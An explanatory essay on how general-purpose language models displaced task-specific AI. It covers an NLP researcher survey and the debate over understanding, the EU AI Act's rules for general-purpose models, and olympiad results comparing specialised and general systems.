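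ChatGPT doesn't show that the 83% were wrong to reject such a strong claim. They rejected the idea that techniques that already existed in 2022 could solve practically any important problem, given whatever data and computers might become available this century. One important exception would make that claim false. Developers have also improved their training techniques since 2022, so later progress doesn't show that the old techniques would have been enough.

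Michael and colleagues treat the statement as a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson". In that 2019 argument, the computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. His claim was about learning methods, so someone could accept it and still expect AI systems to remain task-specific. AlphaZero, for example, fits the Bitter Lesson well, but each AlphaZero network could play only one game.

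It is also still unclear whether the belief in linguistics is right, since one important problem would be enough to justify it. 61% of respondents went further and thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from the previous 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't meet that standard. Those systems used only rough versions of ideas more than 50 years old, such as neurons and attention.

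### The dispute over understanding

Respondents split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, as they had predicted. Researchers had by then been arguing about this for years. Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history, based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, describes how the argument reached a critical point in 2020.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in an academic paper that a model trained only on text learns the form of language without the meaning. Bender had grown tired of arguing on Twitter with people who believed that language models understood what they read. To illustrate the argument, she and Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that learns the patterns in messages between people on land. It can reproduce these patterns fluently, but it never understands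 what the messages are about because it has no experience of life on land.

Bender hoped the paper would end the argument, but it didn't. Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey, wrote a reply as long as a paper. The dispute became more heated after Bender wrote another paper about the dangers of ever larger models, with co-authors including Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that Bender had raised points worth thinking about, but she disliked how the whole field lined up for or against the paper. Bali left Twitter because of the stress.

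Better results could not settle whether language models understand, because the thought experiment already assumes that the octopus writes fluently. A model that writes good answers may, like the octopus, not understand them. In the survey, 51% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, but only 36% agreed that tests using text alone could measure understanding. Agreement that a model could understand rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or from acting in the world, so part of the disagreement was about whether language models lack something that text cannot supply.

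The disagreement was also partly about the word "understand". Michael and colleagues left it undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a model did and still give opposite answers. People on both sides could accept that GPT-3 could do many different tasks, which matters more for the expectation of task-specific AI. But the dispute affected how seriously researchers took the evidence. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, recalls that some of his colleagues thought language models were the wrong kind of thing to study.

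### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT did to research

Some researchers underestimated the transformer from the start. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, remembers that his research team discussed transformers in the summer of 2017 and dismissed them as a fad. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that once BERT was setting records, people assumed transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. He helped run a benchmark, and while checking submitted results he noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He began to expect powerful general systems.

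GPT-3 changed the minds of some researchers who had expected less of it. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions, expecting to show his group that it had only memorised things. After several attempts, he admitted to them that it was more than a trick. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, found that about two thirds of GPT-3's output was good, while GPT-2's had been almost useless.

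These informal trials probably made GPT-3 look stronger than careful tests would have. On SuperGLUE, for example, the best fine-tuned systems still scored well above it. But Callison-Burch was shocked mainly by how little work each task now required. A specialised system might score higher, but it was hard to justify years of work on one if a few lines of instructions did nearly as well.

GPT-3 also caused resentment because OpenAI kept it private and charged for access. Some researchers thought studying it was unscientific, since nobody outside the company could inspect or reproduce it. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered making another benchmark but decided that this would amount to testing a company's product for free.

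Almost everyone else recognized the change when ChatGPT was released. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on "just disappeared" in a day. A week after the release, researchers at one of the field's main conferences were asking whether that conference would be the last. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, recalls that her manager called her a few days later. He told her that the company had dismissed some of its researchers and that the others would have to work on pretraining models or teaching them to follow instructions.

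Students had the most to lose. Callison-Burch, who had the security of a permanent post at Pennsylvania, saw some of them form support groups. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student there, says that nobody he knew left, but people further into their dissertations had to change direction, and some lost their enthusiasm. Dugan had answered the survey at his first conference, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He told Quanta Magazine that he had thought the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence were crazy and had paid them no attention.

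Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, during the shift to general-purpose systems. The interviewees described a cycle. After an important new method appears, researchers rush to apply it to one task after another, which is fairly easy and earns many citations. When the easy results run out, they look for the method's flaws and for alternatives, until somebody finds the next important method.

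Several interviewees thought this cycle was different because so many people now depended on the same few models. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL's online archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year: the one that introduced the transformer (27%) and one that described a method for representing words (21%). Citing BERT doesn't necessarily mean using it, but the figures support the interviewees' impression.

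Some interviewees also spoke of "solving NLP". One contrasted part-of-speech tagging, which researchers had spent about 20 years improving, with newer benchmarks that models mastered within months or a few years. When Gururaja and colleagues asked what "solved" meant, most interviewees became more cautious. They thought a model could solve a particular set of test problems but rarely, if ever, the underlying task.

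The changes also had benefits. Interviewees said that new students could start doing useful research in a few weeks instead of six months, and that people with no background in computer science could learn to build language programs by writing prompts.

### Researchers who were not persuaded

Rogers did not think language models had solved language, so she was not worried about having nothing left to study. She also doubted that they were a fundamental break with the past. She pointed out that since about 2013, NLP researchers had trained systems on large amounts of text in the hope that what they learned would help with other tasks. This is a fair point, and Collobert's group had done it in 2011. But GPT-3 went well beyond the earlier systems in practice, even if the principle was the same. Tal Linzen of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, five or ten years earlier, he would never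 have thought people could get a language model to do what they wanted just by typing an instruction.

Bender continued to regard chatbots as a dead end. McCoy objected to how people study them. He thinks researchers should test what a system can do only when they have access to its training data, because otherwise they cannot tell what was already in that data. The models could still be very capable, but his objection casts doubt on many claims about how they achieve this.

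Bali had a more practical concern. After ChatGPT appeared, developers in India planned to run a model in English and put a translation program in front of it. She gave the example of a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie. A literal translation into Hindi would leave most readers wondering what a key lime pie was. A model that is general across tasks may still be poorly suited to many people who want to use it.

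Hindsight may have coloured all of these recollections. Someone who now works on large models has a reason to remember seeing their promise early, and a dramatic conversion makes a better story than a gradual change of opinion. Callison-Burch said that he had not predicted ChatGPT and didn't think anyone had, while Bowman remembers expecting powerful general systems before GPT-3. The survey shows that researchers disagreed strongly about scale before ChatGPT came out, but it cannot show whether either man's memory is accurate. It is also not entirely independent of the recollections, since Michael and Bowman both worked on the survey and spoke to Quanta Magazine.

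Gururaja and colleagues conducted their interviews closer to the events and checked what people told them against citations and the wording of papers. But they interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field. Most of those who gave up early would not have qualified, so the study probably underestimates how much the changes harmed careers.

### An earlier shock, in 2005

Some researchers felt they had seen this before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT's effect with that of a 2005 talk by Franz Och, a leading translation researcher who had joined Google the year before. Och showed that Google had improved its translation program simply by training part of it on more text. The largest version had used over a trillion words and more than a thousand processors. According to one of the paper's writers, who was in the audience,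 people were visibly shaken, and students worried that their unfinished dissertations had become irrelevant.

Translation programs of that period learned from data but did not use neural networks. To translate an Arabic sentence x, the program looked for the English sentence y with the highest value of

p(y) × p(x | y).

The first factor, from what researchers call a language model, measures how likely the sentence is as English. For example, it favours "major general" over "general major". The model estimated this by counting how often each word followed the few words before it. The second factor measures how well the Arabic matches the English. Engineers can estimate the second factor only from sentences that people have already translated, but any English text can help to estimate the first, so Google could use far more data for the first.

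Saphra and colleagues emphasise that each doubling of the training text improved the translations by about the same amount. If one doubling adds half a point to the score, for instance, ten doublings add five points but require about a thousand times as much text. Later researchers found a similar pattern in neural language models.

For several years, large companies dominated the contests in machine translation into English. Academic groups narrowed the gap by sharing software and pooling their resources, and in 2013 one of them clearly won with modest hardware. It used KenLM, a program that greatly reduced the computing power needed to build large language models of the older, non-neural type. Neural networks then made the whole approach obsolete, sweeping the yearly contests within about two years of their revival for translation. Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

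Saphra and colleagues argue from this history that the advantage of the richest laboratories may be temporary and that unpopular ideas are still worth pursuing, because a few became the basis of neural translation. The history is less encouraging for researchers who hoped to succeed by building knowledge of grammar and meaning into their systems. Despite years of such work, Google's old translation system was still essentially a table of phrases when the company replaced it.

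Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that history does not always repeat. Catching up may be harder this time, because the computing power used for the largest models has grown much faster than chips have improved. The older models were also large but not general. Och's results threatened translation researchers, but those studying summarization or question answering could carry on much as before. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could do all of these tasks, so researchers could no longer escape the competition by switching tasks.

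## The European Union's AI Act and models without a single intended purpose

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, also expected each AI system to do one job, and in April 2021 it proposed a law that would regulate systems according to their purpose. GPT-3, released ten months earlier, had no single purpose. Over the next three years, the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. The final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

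### Sorting systems by intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned the unacceptable uses and placed most of its requirements on the high-risk ones. The preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, says that AI may cause harm "depending on the circumstances regarding its specific application and use".

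A system's risk level therefore depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (the company putting the system on the market) intended, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The high-risk list included choosing job applicants, marking students' work, judging whether someone should get credit and examining asylum applications, but not filtering spam.

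The idea of an intended purpose came from product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams.

Regulating AI by its intended purpose works well for a task-specific system. COMPAS, a program that some American courts used, estimated whether a defendant would reoffend from a few facts, such as age and number of previous arrests. Its maker knew the purpose from the start and could have tested the program for accuracy and racial bias on people like those it would assess. Boine and Rolnick point out that biased predictions of reoffending were among the few concrete examples of harm in the Commission's 2020 policy paper, which set out the approach that the draft Act later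 took. The drafters were apparently thinking mostly of systems like COMPAS.

### GPT-3 under the 2021 draft

A test based on intended purpose fails for GPT-3, which OpenAI offered for almost any task involving English text. No entry on the high-risk list matches that description, so GPT-3 as sold would not have been subject to the high-risk requirements.

Suppose an employer then writes a prompt asking GPT-3 to rank job applicants. Choosing applicants is on the list, so the model is now part of a high-risk system, even though its parameters haven't changed. Somebody has to show that its training data suits the people it will assess, that it is accurate enough for hiring, and that its developers reduced the risks through its design.

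Boine and Rolnick argue that OpenAI could not have done this in advance, because the requirements depend on the use and on the people affected, and a general model has too many possible uses. GPT-3's accuracy, for example, varied so much between tasks that an employer could not judge from its benchmark scores how well it ranks applicants.

The employer knows the purpose but did not build the model and cannot inspect its training data. Boine and Rolnick expected such users to ignore the law, avoid general models for high-risk work, or try to adapt the models themselves. They thought users were unlikely to adapt the models, because many would be schools and local authorities with little money or technical expertise.

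They call compliance impossible, which seems too strong for the testing requirements. An employer could give GPT-3 several hundred old applications and check its rankings for errors and bias without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Their argument is much more convincing for the requirements on data and design, because the model's data and design are already fixed when the employer chooses a purpose.

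The list also missed harms from uses nobody had thought to include. It covered systems that help judges research the law, but not those that help lawyers. In 2023 American lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

### From exemption to postponed duties, 2021 to 2022

Some organisations noticed the gap within months. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

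The first response in the Council was a proposal to exempt general-purpose systems. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). A new Article 52a stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the law's requirements. But anyone who used one for a high-risk purpose would legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

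The Slovenian text proposed a deliberate exemption for general-purpose AI systems, which the Commission's design had overlooked. The exemption followed logically from that design. Uuk rightly describes the text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment.

France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed the approach in May. Providers of general systems that might serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless their instructions explicitly ruled out such uses. Boine and Rolnick note that a provider could probably have avoided these requirements by adding the exclusion to its terms of use.

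The Council's final position kept some of the high-risk duties for general systems but postponed them until the Commission had consulted interested parties, studied the likely effects and specified how the duties should apply. National governments' negotiators settled this text in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

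Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so it could still respond to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed duties for the providers of foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. These duties applied to the model itself, whatever people later used it for.

Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data for bias, and register their models in an EU database. The models would also have to reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and predictability. Providers whose models generated text, images or other content would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

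Boine and Rolnick considered this a significant improvement, but they doubted that anyone could meet the requirement for predictability, since no developer can test every possible prompt in every context. They also objected to relying on companies to assess their own models. The rule could reward the companies least concerned about risk, because a company that reports serious risks may reach the market later than a rival that reports few.

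Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects, and that the negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### The legal definition of a general-purpose model

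The final law replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines this as a model that has "significant generality", can competently carry out "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

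The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision as an example, not a condition. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. A separate definition covers general-purpose AI systems, which are products based on such models. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

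Parliament's version had depended partly on what the developer designed the model to do, whereas the final one depends on what the model can do. This suits models like GPT-3 much better, because many of their abilities come from pretraining without developers choosing each one.

However, the Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how different they must be. An AlphaZero network that only plays chess clearly falls outside the definition. McCann's 2018 network, which could translate, summarise and do eight other language tasks, is harder to classify. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, offers some guidance. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it treats models as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and have trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision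 at scale.

By that standard, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would probably display significant generality, but its weak zero-shot results make it less clear that it performed its tasks "competently".

### Computation as a substitute for generality

The European Commission (2025) tried to clarify the boundary in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

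For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³.

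That is about three times the threshold. The Commission chose 10²³ operations because that is roughly how much compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, the kind of model recital 98 describes. The amount of data is large by recent standards, since a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ operations only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3 used.

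GPT-2 would fall far short. It would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens, but its 40 gigabytes of text contained only around 10 billion, so OpenAI would have had to train it on all of that text about a thousand times. GPT-2 did most tasks poorly, so this seems a better answer than the one based on its number of parameters.

The amount of computation used in training is a convenient substitute for generality because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Testing generality directly would require an agreed list of tasks and a passing score for each, and developers could then train their models for those tests. Computation also reflects the size of the model and the amount of training data. With GPT-3, larger models trained on the same amount of text did better on most tasks, which is some evidence that computation and generality are connected.

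Training computation is only loosely connected to generality, though. A developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one below it may qualify if it is unusually versatile. The number of operations is therefore a first indication, and a model's status still depends on the legal definition.

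### The most capable models

The Act has a second tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Classification depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that meets it one year may be well behind the leaders the next.

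Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times the estimate for GPT-3. A model with as many parameters as GPT-3 would cross this threshold after training on about 9.5 trillion tokens. The provider must then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

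A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated in a field that changes this fast. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, so a dangerous model might stay below 10²⁵, while cheaper hardware could bring many ordinary models above it. To account for both developments, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary.

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, test them against deliberate misuse, protect them from theft or tampering and report serious incidents.

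### Changes up to late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its removal from the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

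In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. It left the definitions of general-purpose models and high-impact capabilities unchanged, and its preamble does not mention the 10²⁵ threshold. However, it postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, such as hiring, these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, more than two years after the provisions on general models, which lawmakers had added late in the process, began to apply.

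The amendment clarified the term "safety component" by referring to the purpose that the provider chooses. But its ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent applies whatever purpose the provider states. The ban covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images if its provider has not taken adequate precautions, so it could apply to an image generator sold for making every kind of picture.

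### A flaw in the law or successful adaptation

On one reading, general models exposed a basic flaw in regulating AI by its use. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators, and that a system with no specific purpose is hard to place in any of the risk levels. Boine and Rolnick compare the later provisions to forcing a square peg into a round hole, since the rest of the law was built around end uses. They also note that GPT-3 was already available when the Commission published its proposal, so advances made after the law was written only partly explain the problem.

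Uuk accepts that the proposal had a gap but thinks the law adapted as it should. The Council was working on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, Parliament developed the idea further, and the final Act created an AI Office that can update the details without new legislation. Uuk helped to shape the provisions, so he has an interest in this account. The dates support his important point that ChatGPT made an already known problem urgent. They are weaker evidence that the process would have produced good rules without ChatGPT, because the Council first proposed an exemption and finally a postponement.

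Regulating by use still makes sense for many harms. A biased system that rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether it was built for hiring or for general use. The Commission mistakenly assumed that rules about uses would be enough, and the final Act corrects this by adding rules about models.

Boine and Rolnick criticized Parliament's version in 2023, and the final law answers some of their criticisms, for instance by dropping the requirement for predictability. Their objection still holds where both sets of rules apply. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, and the Act still defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The model's developer must now supply some of the information the employer needs, but the employer has no control over how the model was trained.

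## Specialised and general systems in the same contests

Programming and mathematics contests give everyone the same problems and score the answers by fixed rules, so they are a good test of the expectation that a specialised system will always beat a general one. Comparing a general chatbot with a program made for hiring is harder, because people disagree about which applicant was best.

### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 programming olympiad

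The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. In 2024 contestants had ten hours for six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, such as versions with smaller inputs, and a program earns the points for a subtask by passing its tests. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs for each problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

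In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a system that it had specialised for this contest with a later, more general one. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Engineers gave it further training on difficult programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

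1. The engineers split each problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. o1-ioi also wrote code that produced 256 random test inputs for each subtask. The 10,000 programs ran on these inputs, and those with identical outputs went into the same group.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of each program's quality and penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
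4. The system submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask, up to the limit of 50.

The general system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used none of this machinery. OpenAI gave it each problem in full, collected 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points out of 600.

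| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 395.64 |

o1-ioi took part live under the students' rules and finished in the middle of the field. Its much higher score with 10,000 submissions means that it had often written a better program than the ones the procedure picked.

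### How o3 checked its programs

o3 often tested a fast program against a slow one that was easier to get right. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. A brute-force program tries every run. This is simple to write but far too slow for a list of 100,000 numbers, which has about five billion runs. A cleverer program goes through the list only once, but it is easier to make a mistake in it. On lists of five or six numbers both programs finish instantly, so if their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong.

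In one example OpenAI published, o3 wrote both kinds of program for a problem about strings of letters and compared them on random strings of up to four letters. OpenAI reports that nobody designed this strategy and that it emerged from reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since training that rewards correct programs will also favour habits that catch mistakes in time. The strategy does part of what o1-ioi's procedure did, which was to compare programs on generated inputs, but o3 used it while still working on its answer and could fix the mistakes it found.

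### What the comparison cannot show

The result doesn't show that hand-designed strategies are useless, because o3 was also a better-trained model. OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with o1-ioi's procedure added, which would have separated the effect of the strategies from the effect of better training.

OpenAI also ran o3 on the 2024 problems after the contest. It says that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search of that data found none of the problems. Even so, a company can repeat a retrospective test or decide not to publish the result, while o1-ioi had one live attempt.

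In a more informative comparison from the same paper, OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers. The general o1 reached a rating of 1,673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1,807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214, a total gain of 541 points. o3, the next general model, reached 2,724, another 510 points higher. Specialising o1 was therefore a reasonable choice for a contest in 2024 but a poor long-term strategy.

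Selection procedures that people had designed for programming contests still helped other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a similar procedure to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. On the 2025 IOI problems, choosing 50 of its programs at random scored 300.10, and choosing the answers with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done for o3, scored 277.36. The hand-designed procedure scored 446.75 and was the only one of the three to reach gold.

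### The mathematical olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, which contestants attempt in two sessions of four and a half hours. Most problems require a proof, so graders have to read the whole argument.

Google DeepMind used two specialised systems in 2024. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero had learned board games. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025), one point short of gold.

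The systems also had help that students don't get, since people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Deep Think, a version of Google's general model Gemini, scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the students' time limit. The programmer Simon Willison found this much more impressive than the 2024 result because a single model had done it without the extra time or the translation. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces an announcement by the model's developer Alexander Wei, who said that it followed the students' time limits and had no internet access or other tools. OpenAI said that the model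 was not made for the IMO.

Before this result, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

The seven extra points are weak evidence of progress by themselves, since the problems change every year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates the five problems the models solved as easy or medium, and argues that they required nothing earlier models hadn't already shown. Neither model solved the one hard problem. But the models worked without human translation or extra days, which was a real change regardless of the problems' difficulty.

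The general models also had some preparation. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a team of three at OpenAI who set out, a few months before the contest, to use olympiad problems to train a model to reason for hours, though their aims went beyond mathematics. Google's team built its own olympiad benchmarks to guide its work. The 2025 results show that a general model with some preparation can beat the specialised systems of a year earlier, but they don't show that it could do so without that preparation.

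### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42 on the IMO problems. Only seven of the 666 students did as well, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and sent its answers to the organisers for grading.

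The American investor Deedy Das then reported perfect scores for four other models in his own test. The Romanian newspaper article *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents had graded the answers. The chip company NVIDIA also entered a system, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

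| Year | System | Points | Who graded it | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO graders | Google, quoting the IMO's president |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former IMO medallists | OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders | Huawei |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders | Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders | NVIDIA |
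| 2026 | Four models tested by Das | 42 each | AI agents | Das |

The evidence for the perfect scores of 2026 therefore consists of the companies' announcements and an investor's informal test. It is also unclear how far Huawei and Xiaohongshu had specialised their systems, so their results are better evidence of AI's progress in mathematics than of the value of generality.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) applied one workflow, built around general models, to the 2026 problems from the mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming olympiads. The workflow reached the gold threshold in all four, solving all six mathematics problems and scoring 30 out of 30 in physics. It was not an official entrant. An AI model graded the physics and chemistry answers, though people checked its grades, and the mathematics problems had already been translated into formal language. Still, the same workflow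 handled all four subjects, whereas o1-ioi's procedure for comparing programs would not have helped with a chemistry problem.

### Specialised versions of a general model

NVIDIA's mathematics entry allows a more controlled comparison, because its two specialised models were made from its general one. Moshkov and colleagues started with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on about 415,000 examples of writing, correcting and judging proofs, and trained another with reinforcement learning on about 9,600 problems.

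On 30 test problems worth 210 points, the general model scored 162 and the specialised ones 165 and 180. A system that combined all three scored 188, though it used more computation. Three other AI models graded the answers, probably too generously. At the IMO itself, the same kind of AI grading gave about 32 points where the official graders gave 30, because it credited two proofs that were mostly wrong. But grading errors could explain the specialised models' lead only if they favoured those models, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

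In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report the most striking success for specialisation. They collected 22,000 problems from past contests and online platforms, had a general model write solutions with its reasoning, and fine-tuned NVIDIA's models on the results. The table gives the percentage of points each model earned on the 2025 IOI problems with a single attempt.

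| Model | Parameters | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, general | 30 billion | 21.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, specialised | 30 billion | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, general | 550 billion | 45.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, specialised | 550 billion | 59.4 |
| GLM-5.2, general | – | 66.0 |

After specialisation, the small Nano model beat a general model about 18 times its size. This is a strong practical argument for specialising, since small models are cheaper to run. But GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat all of them, including the specialised Ultra model, which was trained on solutions GLM-5.2 had written.

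For the 2026 IOI, the group added a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The software groups similar programs and submits ten varied ones, and the scores on each subtask go into the prompt for the next round. In the last round of the contest, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead, and the software tested them on generated inputs before choosing ten.

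This system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27 and the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. It ran during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same time and submission limits as the students. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors at once, so the comparison with students is fair on time but not on resources.

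Most of the success came from techniques that work for programming contests in general. When Ficek and colleagues later ran the standard five rounds without the enlarged last one, five runs averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the live score.

GLM-5.2 was not tested with GenCorrect. It might have scored higher still, or been too slow. For the contest, Ficek and colleagues compressed their own model by storing its parameters less precisely. This cut its single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, so it could try many more programs in five hours. The result shows that a specialised system can beat every student in a contest, but not that it can beat the best general model given the same help.

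Protein-structure prediction is better evidence that some jobs need a specialised system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes, often about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Its network was trained on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. It then outputs the position of each atom.

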